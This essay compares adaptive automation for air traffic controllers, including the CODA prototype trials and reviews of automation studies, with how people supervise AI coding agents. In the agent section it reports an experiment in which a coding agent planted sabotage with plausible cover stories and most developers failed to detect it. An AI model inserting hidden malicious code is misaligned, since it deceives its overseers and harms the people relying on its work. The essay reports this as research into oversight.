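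Clamann tested authority more directly. His 40 novices each did one trial of simulated air traffic control in which the computer imposed the changes and one in which it suggested them. While the aid was on, they performed significantly better if the computer had suggested it than if the computer had imposed it. Clamann did not find the advantage he had expected from imposing changes when the aid helped with analysis and decisions. He had reasoned that considering a suggestion would compete with the thinking those tasks require.

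People who can choose when to accept help may finish what they are doing first, which would be a real advantage of asking them. They may also accept help mainly when the traffic suits the aid, which would make the aided minutes easier and the comparison exaggerate the benefit of choice. Either way, the advantage was in the automated periods, but performance after the aid turns off matters more for a controller in light traffic.

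In Vogl and colleagues' handover experiment, the aviators also had better comprehension when they made the switches themselves. Johnson describes related work by Sauer and colleagues, in which people under high stress used more active strategies and were more self-confident when they controlled the level of automation. They sometimes reported more workload, fatigue and anxiety when poor performance triggered the change than when an event triggered it or they made it themselves. Under low stress, Sauer and colleagues found no clear advantage for any arrangement in performance on the main task.

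Returning a task because a controller's performance has dropped can feel like a reprimand. If she misses an event in a quiet sector and immediately gets a task back, she may conclude that the system is judging her work. Offering the task because traffic has fallen doesn't imply criticism, even if the task and timing are the same.

### What controllers asked for

CODA's designers held three workshops in Toulouse between November 2023 and October 2024. Veyrié and colleagues report that five students and eight expert instructors, each with more than 15 years of experience, took part. Four of the instructors attended the first workshop and two attended each of the others. The figures below come from the last workshop, so they are the opinions of two people looking at a prototype, not measurements of what controllers need.

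The prototype gave controllers five seconds to refuse when the assistant started to take over a task. The instructors called this "much too short" and thought ten seconds would be better and fifteen better still. They also wanted to be able to take a task back at any time before the assistant had started on it.

A rough calculation shows why a few seconds matter. Suppose a controller spends 40% of her time in radio exchanges of eight seconds each, and needs three free seconds to read a notice and refuse. If a five-second window opens during an exchange, she can use it only if the exchange ends within two seconds. She therefore misses three-quarters of those windows, or 30% of all notices. With ten seconds she misses 5%, and with fifteen she misses none. (The figures are invented, and they ignore new calls that begin while she is reading.)

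In light traffic the radio is quieter and a returned task is seldom urgent, so the system could leave an offer open for a minute or more. The five-second limit makes sense only if speed matters, as it might when the system is taking tasks from a controller before a surge in traffic.

The instructors also wanted the timeline to show mode changes five or six minutes ahead, because a change affects how they plan. One said that three minutes "becomes uncomfortable". Five or six minutes' notice is hard to give when returning tasks. On the invented figures for the twelve-minute lull, returning tasks was worthwhile only if the lull lasted more than eight minutes. To give five minutes' notice, the system would have to forecast traffic at least 13 minutes ahead.

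The requirement is even harder to meet if alertness is the trigger, because the system would have to predict five minutes ahead that the controller will lose concentration. It can predict changes in traffic much more easily. Controllers' wish for predictable changes is therefore a reason to use traffic to decide when to offer a task, even though traffic is a poor indicator of whether the controller needs it.

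Some of the controllers' other requests would reduce the work of supervising the assistant, which relieves them of little if they have to verify everything it does. One said that controllers "don't want to lose time by checking". They wanted a symbol on the radar display beside anything the assistant had changed, and a simple fatigue alert instead of a continuous readout of their mental state.

They recommended only moderate use of the assistant, to keep up their skills. This could mean returning tasks regularly, or automating fewer of them in the first place, which avoids handovers altogether. Marsman and colleagues had proposed a similar limit, that CODA should never take over more than the controller could safely resume if the system failed. They also wanted to avoid frequent changes, but noted that the maximum frequency still needed scientific support.

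In the early design, Marsman and colleagues assumed for the time being that controllers could not override the system. The later design, which Veyrié and colleagues describe, lets controllers approve, refuse and reclaim tasks.

Controllers could also help set the rule before a shift starts. CODA's team used online questionnaires to collect 215 judgements, not only from expert controllers but also from project partners and students, about whether automation should increase, decrease or stay the same in a given combination of traffic, task load and mental state. A control centre could ask its own controllers the same questions about light traffic and use their answers to set the thresholds. The system would still decide when a task changes hands.

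In *Joint Cognitive Human Machine Systems* (2024), the International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA) objects to moving controllers from controlling traffic to monitoring it. It cites Paul Fitts, who argued in 1951 that people in a future air traffic system should have active rather than passive roles. IFATCA also insists that controllers stay in control. These are reasons to offer tasks back to controllers without forcing them to accept.

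### What the reviews found

Saghafian, Moltubakk and colleagues (2023), in *The Effectiveness of Adaptive Automation in Human-Technology Interaction*, compared the two approaches across domains. From 7,591 publications on automation and remote operation, they selected 44 that mentioned adaptive automation, then narrowed these to 14 with experimental or other empirical findings. Six concerned cars, five aerospace and one ships, and two had no specified sector. The review doesn't list air traffic control as a separate category, so its findings are at best indirect evidence about controllers.

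| Outcome | General tendency in the review |
|---|---|
| Overall performance | Better when the system decides, at least in normal conditions |
| Situation awareness | Better when the person decides |
| Trust | Higher when the person decides |
| Workload | Mixed: one study favours the person on self-ratings, and another favours the system on self-ratings and objective measures together |

Saghafian and colleagues caution that these are general patterns, not statistical estimates, and that some rest on very few studies. One of the 14 studies found that neither approach achieved the best performance while maintaining situation awareness. Inconsistent terms also complicate the comparison, because some researchers count changes made by the person as a form of adaptive automation.

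If the pattern holds for controllers, the choice depends on the automation's purpose. In heavy traffic, better overall performance is a good reason to let the system decide when to help. In light traffic, a sector usually runs smoothly anyway, and the purpose of returning a task is to improve the controller's awareness, which favours giving her the decision, or at least a large part in it.

The review also reports that people who can choose the level of automation tend to prefer a low or intermediate one and change it as little as possible. A controller who starts a quiet shift searching for conflicts may therefore keep doing so, which would achieve the aim without any switching. But if the machine is doing the search when traffic falls, the same reluctance could leave it doing so all night. An adaptable system would then need to prompt the controller to take the search back. Sauer and colleagues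 suggested prompts for the opposite case, when an operator overlooks available help.

The review and the meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues both find that more automation is a drawback when the automation fails. Returning tasks is meant to prepare controllers for such failures. Whether the system or the controller decides when to return a task, performance in normal conditions doesn't indicate whether this preparation works.

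Johnson's larger review of 35 experiments found that adaptive automation improved task performance by about 0.35 standard deviations, reduced workload by 0.50 and increased trust by roughly 0.40. However, it counted a system as adaptive whether the machine or the person made the changes, and it compared such systems with fixed automation or manual work. The averages therefore show that flexible automation can help, but they don't show whether the machine or the person should control it.

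The large reduction in workload is also not a reason to use adaptive automation in light traffic, when the controller may already have too little to do. A few participants in the experiments Johnson reviewed were bored when adaptive systems did a lot of the work. Her comparison of triggers is more relevant. Triggers based on the person's state had the strongest effects, and those based on performance had the smallest and least consistent ones. State-based triggers are also the hardest to announce five minutes ahead, so the most effective triggers may be the least predictable for controllers.

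### CODA's trial with controllers

The CODA team tested a prototype in Madrid in March 2025. Four controllers worked in a realistic simulator and spoke by radio to people playing the pilots (Bonelli, 2025, *Human-Machine Performance Envelope*). Traffic rose steadily in one scenario, had two sharp peaks in another, and fell gradually after a busy period in the third. The third is closest to the situation in which a system would return tasks.

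For technical reasons, the prototype assigned the assistant whole flights instead of separate routine tasks. At the low level of autonomy, the controller had to approve each proposal. At the high level, the system assigned selected flights by itself, and the controller could take them back. A yellow circle on the display marked the flights that the assistant was handling.

| Area | Reported result |
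|---|---|
| Vigilance and situation awareness | Improved |
| Stress and fatigue | Reduced |
| Mental workload | No significant change |
| Conflicts in peak traffic | Fewer |
| Efficiency of operations | Slightly better |
| Cost efficiency and number of flights handled | No measurable change |

Bonelli attributes the workload result partly to unfamiliarity and partly to the need to monitor the flights the assistant was handling. CODA's announcement of its final validation results instead lists workload among the improvements. The announcement also covers a workshop and a smaller simulation, which might explain the difference. Bonelli's account is the better source on the Madrid trial because it is more specific.

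The results are encouraging, but they are weak evidence. Bonelli gives no effect sizes or statistical tests. With four controllers, a two-sided sign test that counted each person once would give p = 0.125 even if all four improved on a measure. He also reports effects only for the whole trial, without separating the falling-traffic scenario from the others or the low level of autonomy from the high one. The trial therefore doesn't show whether controllers did better when the system asked first, or whether getting flights back in a lull helped them.

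A controller who gets back the search for conflicts has to look at every aircraft, including those she has been handling all along, whereas one who gets back a flight has to learn what the assistant has done with that aircraft and fit it into her plan. Getting back a flight could be easier in a quiet sector, and it gives her an aircraft to control. But a flight that is suitable for the assistant because it crosses the sector without affecting other aircraft will add little to her understanding of the traffic.

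The trial is also relevant to the instructors' request for advance notice. The system predicted workload and fatigue reasonably well compared with expectations, but its predictions of stress and vigilance were less accurate and changed too little. A system would most need to predict vigilance in order to give five minutes' notice before returning a task to a controller who is losing concentration. Measuring the controller's current state with EEG worked better, according to Bonelli, but it gives no advance notice.

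### Regulation and use in control rooms

No control centre seems to use automation that hands tasks back to controllers when traffic falls. CODA, one of the most developed proposals, is a research prototype at the second of nine levels of technical readiness. Veyrié and colleagues state that it is neither certified nor part of a working control system.

European guidance already covers systems that reallocate tasks during operation. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on artificial intelligence in 2024. According to Veyrié and colleagues, the agency's Level 2 covers systems in which people and AI work together under human oversight, and it separates task allocation that designers fix in advance from allocation that changes during operation. The more advanced category, Level 2B, includes systems that can adjust strategies and reallocate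 tasks in real time while the person and the machine keep a shared picture of the situation.

The guidance therefore allows task allocation to change under certain conditions. Developers should document how tasks are divided, preserve human oversight, and give users timely information they can understand. Returning the search for conflicts to the controller without a clear message would be hard to reconcile with these conditions. A proposal that the controller can accept or refuse fits them more easily, though they don't necessarily exclude a system that decides by itself. EASA wrote the paper for machine learning, so a simple rule based on the number of aircraft might fall outside it, even if it had the same effect on the controller.

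When control centres combine sectors in quiet hours, a person makes the decision. The SESAR Joint Undertaking describes a CODA assistant that might help a controller by requesting that a sector be split. An assistant could also suggest combining two quiet sectors, which would give one controller more traffic to handle and let the other rest. The supervisor who approved the change could ask both controllers how tired they were.

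## What carries over to people who supervise AI agents?

An AI agent is a program that works through a task in many steps, for example by writing code, running it and fixing what fails. Like controllers, people who supervise several agents have to notice when work they aren't doing goes wrong. Before these agents existed, researchers tried adaptive automation in a similar job, supervising uncrewed military vehicles.

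In *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009) gave 16 young adults a series of five-minute simulated reconnaissance missions. Participants identified targets from an uncrewed aircraft, decided what a ground vehicle should do when it stopped, and answered radio messages. They also had to press a key whenever a symbol on the map jumped to a new position, eight times per mission. The researchers used these key presses to judge how well each person was keeping up with the situation.

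Everyone worked without help for the first half of each mission. In the static condition, software then began identifying the targets. In the adaptive condition, it did so only if the person had noticed fewer than half of the first four jumps. In the manual condition, participants never got help.

| Measure | Manual | Static | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps noticed in the second half | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
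| Questions about the situation answered correctly in the second half | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload rating for the whole mission (0 to 100) | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

People noticed significantly more jumps in the adaptive condition than in the static one (p < 0.02) and rated their workload lower (p < 0.001). The difference in their answers was not significant. (The paper gives the improvement in noticing jumps as 54% in one place and 34% in another. The averages imply about 35%.)

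It is hard to see why the adaptive condition did better, because it was almost identical to the static one. Every participant fell below the threshold in the harder missions, and in the easier ones only three people stayed above it the first time and one the second. Each person did four adaptive missions, so help came on in about 60 of the 64, at the same point as in the static condition. Leaving out the people who got no help didn't change the results. The advantage may be a fluke, or the conditions may have differed in some way that the paper doesn't describe.

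The comparison with manual work is more convincing. When software took over one task, people had more attention for the others. This supports relieving people of work, but it doesn't show whether they benefit from getting tasks back. The software helped people who were missing things, and it kept the task until the mission ended.

In *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007) expected that small teams would one day supervise many autonomous robots and hear from them only when the situation became critical. They argued that these operators would need to do more than monitor passively.

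### One engineer and 64 agents

In May 2026 the engineer Jarred Sumner used AI agents to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig into another called Rust. The original had 535,496 lines, and the work took 11 days. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes running about 64 copies of the AI model Claude at once. One copy would write a piece of code, at least two others would look for faults in it, and the agents then applied the fixes. (Anthropic, which makes Claude, owns Bun and employs Sumner, so his account is not a neutral one.)

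He could not have read the whole finished change, which added about a million lines. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a study of developers who run several agents, cites an estimate that a focused person reads 20 to 40 lines of code a minute. At that speed, one reading would take between 420 and 840 hours, more than the 264 hours in 11 days.

Sumner instead read samples of the output for signs that the process was going wrong. When he found a fault, he usually changed the agents' instructions and left the code to them. About two minutes into the first full run, for example, agents began using commands that disturbed each other's unfinished work, so he had the instructions changed to forbid those commands. He relied heavily on an existing set of automatic tests with more than a million checks, and confirmed that the tests were running. The new version introduced 19 known faults,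 all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently.

The number of agents is a poor measure of his workload, because he managed them in four groups and most of their exchanges were with each other. His account doesn't measure his alertness either. It does show that he knew the manual task well, because he had written the first version of Bun himself in about a year, starting with a line-by-line translation from another language. His success fits the idea that people supervise better when they can do the work, but one expert's experience isn't enough to test it.

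### What supervisors do while they wait

More often, developers run a few agents on separate tasks. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 people at a Microsoft research organisation who regularly work this way, usually with three agents at a time. They typically started extra agents because they had nothing to do while waiting for the first. One wanted to keep the agents "and myself busy". Another, who had five or six running, described "pretty much always answering questions from the machine".

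All 14 found that coordinating and monitoring the work took effort. While absorbed in one agent's task, they would miss that another had stopped to ask a question. This is closer to overload than to boredom, although it began with a lull.

The team then built a tool that helps plan the work and shows which agents need attention. Sixteen developers tried it in short coding tasks and completed 63% more of them than without it. They reported less effort in keeping track of the agents, and they used at least some of the attention this saved to supervise more of them, averaging one more at the busiest point. But they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents.

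Other developers leave the agents alone for a while. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) observed 19 experienced developers, who described waiting as a separate stage from monitoring. While waiting, one planned the next task, and another did other work or watched YouTube. A controller in a quiet sector can't look away like this, because she has to keep watching for something that may never happen. Developers can inspect the result later, so a light workload need not leave them less attentive when they do.

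Developers do much of their oversight before and after the agent works. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes oversight as starting with configuration and planning and continuing through verification. The vigilance experiments, in which people watch a process as it runs, therefore apply to only part of the job.

### Approvals, missed errors and skill

A coding agent may ask for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. New users of the agent Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users give it more freedom, according to *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, The Decoder's press report on an Anthropic study.

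Supervisors may stop reading an agent's approval requests carefully because they trust the agent, or because they are weary of the requests. Gomes and McPeak, of the coding-tool company Cursor, write that people pay less attention to such requests after seeing enough of them. They were introducing a feature meant to reduce the number of requests, so they had a reason to stress the problem. But *Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction* (Hinss, Brock and Roy, 2022) describes people growing used to safety alerts in the same way in health care, mining and construction. An approval request gives the supervisor something to do, as some of MINIMA's messages did for controllers, but the supervisor can answer it without understanding the task.

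The most direct evidence on missed errors comes from an experiment with more than 100 developers, cited by Long and colleagues. A coding agent inserted sabotage into its work, and 94% of the developers failed to detect it. Even with explicit warnings, 56% accepted the malicious code. Minimal review accounted for 67% of the failures, plausible cover stories for 22%, and trust built up through routine use for 11%.

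People may catch ordinary mistakes more often than sabotage, because sabotage is meant to look harmless. Still, if most of these developers missed the sabotage because they hardly looked at the code, more practice at writing code would help only if it also made them look at the code more carefully.

Fatigue may make it harder to switch between agents. In laboratory tasks, people are slower and less accurate just after a switch, and in several studies that Hinss and colleagues reviewed, this effect grew over one to three hours. One study found no such increase, but its participants responded faster after a switch when they had more time to prepare. None of these people were supervising AI agents. By analogy, a supervisor might do better to review several results from one project together than to answer each agent as soon as it finishes.

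Most of the evidence on skill is self-reported. For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. More than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work to Claude, a share that has probably grown with newer models. Some worried about losing the skills needed to write and criticise code. A security engineer recalled that Claude had made a proposal that was "really smart in the dangerous way", a problem only someone with experience would have recognised. That is a good reason to value manual skill, but the survey did not test participants' skills before and after months of using agents.

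### Three ways to give work back

Some developers already do things that resemble returning tasks to a controller:

| Practice | Use with agents | Evidence that it improves supervision of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Doing a share of the tasks by hand in quiet periods | Some developers write the difficult parts themselves, though not specifically in quiet periods | No known test; an analogy with the engine-monitoring experiment |
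| Writing one's own solution before reading the agent's | Some write a plan or an outline of the code first | No known test; indirect support from a military simulation |
| Taking over a task that an agent has started | Developers correct some of the agents' work by hand, usually after it is finished | No known test; an analogy with returning a task to a controller |

For people who supervise AI agents, doing some tasks by hand is the closest match to the 1996 experiment. In that experiment, people caught more of the machine's failures after ten minutes of manual work. In the online discussions that Park and colleagues analysed, one developer still codes "the tricky architectural decisions" by hand because this forces people to understand what the agent is building.

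If manual practice helps as supporters of adaptive automation believe, people who supervise AI agents should sometimes do the same kind of work they review. Anthropic's staff tended to give Claude work that was boring, simple or easy to check, and to keep design for themselves. This keeps them practised at design, but the faults they have to catch may be in the routine code they no longer write.

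The second practice has better indirect support. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe a simulation by Rovira and colleagues in which people chose which friendly unit should engage which enemy. Some had software that listed the possible pairings with facts about each, and others had software that ranked the pairings or recommended the best one. When the software was wrong, people with rankings or recommendations made much worse decisions, but people with only the facts did not. The harm was greater when the software was right 80% of the time than when it was right 60%, probably because people relied on it more.

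One explanation is that people who receive a recommendation stop working out alternatives. A coding agent usually presents a finished solution, so its supervisor may stop working them out too. If she wrote her own answer first, she could compare the agent's solution with it. The simulation supports this reasoning, but nobody in it wrote an answer first, so it didn't test whether doing so helps.

An outline takes less effort to write than a complete solution, which would also make the agent's work redundant. One developer in Park and colleagues' sample writes pseudocode, a rough version of the program in plain steps, and has the model fill it in. The pseudocode limits what the agent builds, and writing it means the developer knows the design.

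Developers in the same study took over corrections when the change was simple or when they expected further instructions to waste time. They did this to work faster, not to stay alert. Taking over halfway through a task is harder, because the supervisor has to find out what the agent has already changed and what it was about to do. Controllers face the same difficulty when they take over a task, but the supervisor can stop the agent first.

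Researchers could test the first practice by adapting the engine-monitoring experiment. Developers would review agents' work for 40 minutes, with a known number of errors planted in it. One group would then do similar work by hand for ten minutes, a second would take a break and a third would carry on reviewing. The researchers would count the planted errors each group caught in the next 40 minutes. Comparing the first two groups would show whether a break alone helps as much as manual work. The planted errors would be harmless as long as the code never reached a working system.

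### Where the comparison with controllers breaks down

| | Controller | Supervisor of AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Deadlines | Aircraft keep moving while she thinks | She can often pause an agent or leave its finished work until later |
| Manual skill | She has trained to do the task by hand | She may never have learned it |
| Scope | One sector | Often several unrelated tasks |
| Quiet periods | Depend on the traffic | End whenever she starts more agents |

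Returning a task to a person is safer when the rest of the work can pause. If five agents finish while a supervisor is coding by hand, their results can wait, but a controller must deal with an early surge in traffic at once. The exception is an agent that can change a live system. Gomes and McPeak point out that agents often run close to passwords, files and systems already in use. A harmful command may leave the supervisor less time to react than a conflict between aircraft leaves a controller.

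Returning a task to a supervisor doesn't help if the supervisor can't do it. Many people who supervise AI agents may be in this position. Anthropic later used about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, from October 2025 to April 2026, to examine whether people without formal coding experience can direct an agent through complex technical work, but reported that it did not yet have a full answer.

Such a person could still do other parts of the job, such as writing down what the program should do before the agent starts and trying out the finished program herself. Developers in Park and colleagues' study did both. This would give her practice in judging the result, but it wouldn't teach her to find a security flaw in the code.

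The case for manual work is also weaker when a supervisor has several unrelated tasks. A controller who searches for conflicts by hand looks at aircraft that she will keep supervising for at least a few minutes. But a developer who repairs a payment page learns little that would help her check an agent's changes to a search engine. To refresh the knowledge she needs, she would have to choose a task from the project she will review next.

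The last difference is probably the most important. Controllers can't bring in more aircraft when traffic falls, so an adaptive system can use the lull to return work to them. The developers whom Long and colleagues interviewed filled their lulls with more agents, so a rule that returns work only in quiet periods might never apply. Someone would first have to limit the number of agents. The supervisor could do this herself, but she is also the one who feels she is wasting time. A limit is only a rough safeguard, because six agents on simple tasks may demand less of her than two on difficult ones, and the number of agents doesn't measure how alert she is.

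### Six agents or two

In an invented example, each agent needs three minutes of review every 30 minutes. Six agents take up 18 minutes of every half hour, or 60% of the supervisor's time, and two take up six minutes, or 20%.

The gaps between reviews differ even more. If reviews are evenly spaced, with six agents she does a review every five minutes and has two minutes in between. That adds up to 12 free minutes in each half hour, but she can't do much with them two minutes at a time. With two agents, she does a review every 15 minutes and has 12 minutes in between.

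She could use one of these longer gaps in each half hour to work by hand, perhaps writing a function or a set of tests for the project that the agents are working on. She would then be busy for 60% of her time, as she would be with six agents. If she loses two minutes of each gap to picking up where she left off, she gets 40 minutes of settled work in two hours. Assume that this is enough for one task and that an agent finishes a task every 30 minutes:

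| Arrangement over two hours | Time occupied | Tasks by agents | Tasks by hand | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents, gaps left free | 20% | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Two agents and some manual work | 60% | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Six agents | 60% | 24 | 0 | 24 |

How much output a supervisor loses by doing a task herself depends on how much work is waiting. If only eight tasks are waiting, she can do one and leave seven to the agents, and everything still gets done. If there is a long backlog, choosing manual work over running four more agents means losing 15 of the 24 tasks that could have been finished, or about 63%. That is a large loss for a benefit that nobody has demonstrated with agents.

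Stopping the agents temporarily reduces output much less. In an eight-hour day, six agents finish 96 tasks. If their supervisor stops all of them for one 40-minute block and does a task by hand, they finish 88 and she adds one, so the day's output falls by about 7%. She also gets 40 minutes without interruption, which a controller can't get by stopping traffic.

She could also spend her free time on longer reviews instead of manual work. With two agents, spending nine minutes on each review instead of three would again occupy 60% of her time. In the sabotage experiment, developers missed the malicious code mainly because they barely reviewed it, so longer reviews might catch more errors than manual practice would. If there were a backlog, longer reviews would reduce output as much as manual work would, but someone who has never written much code could still do them if they can read it well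 enough to question it.
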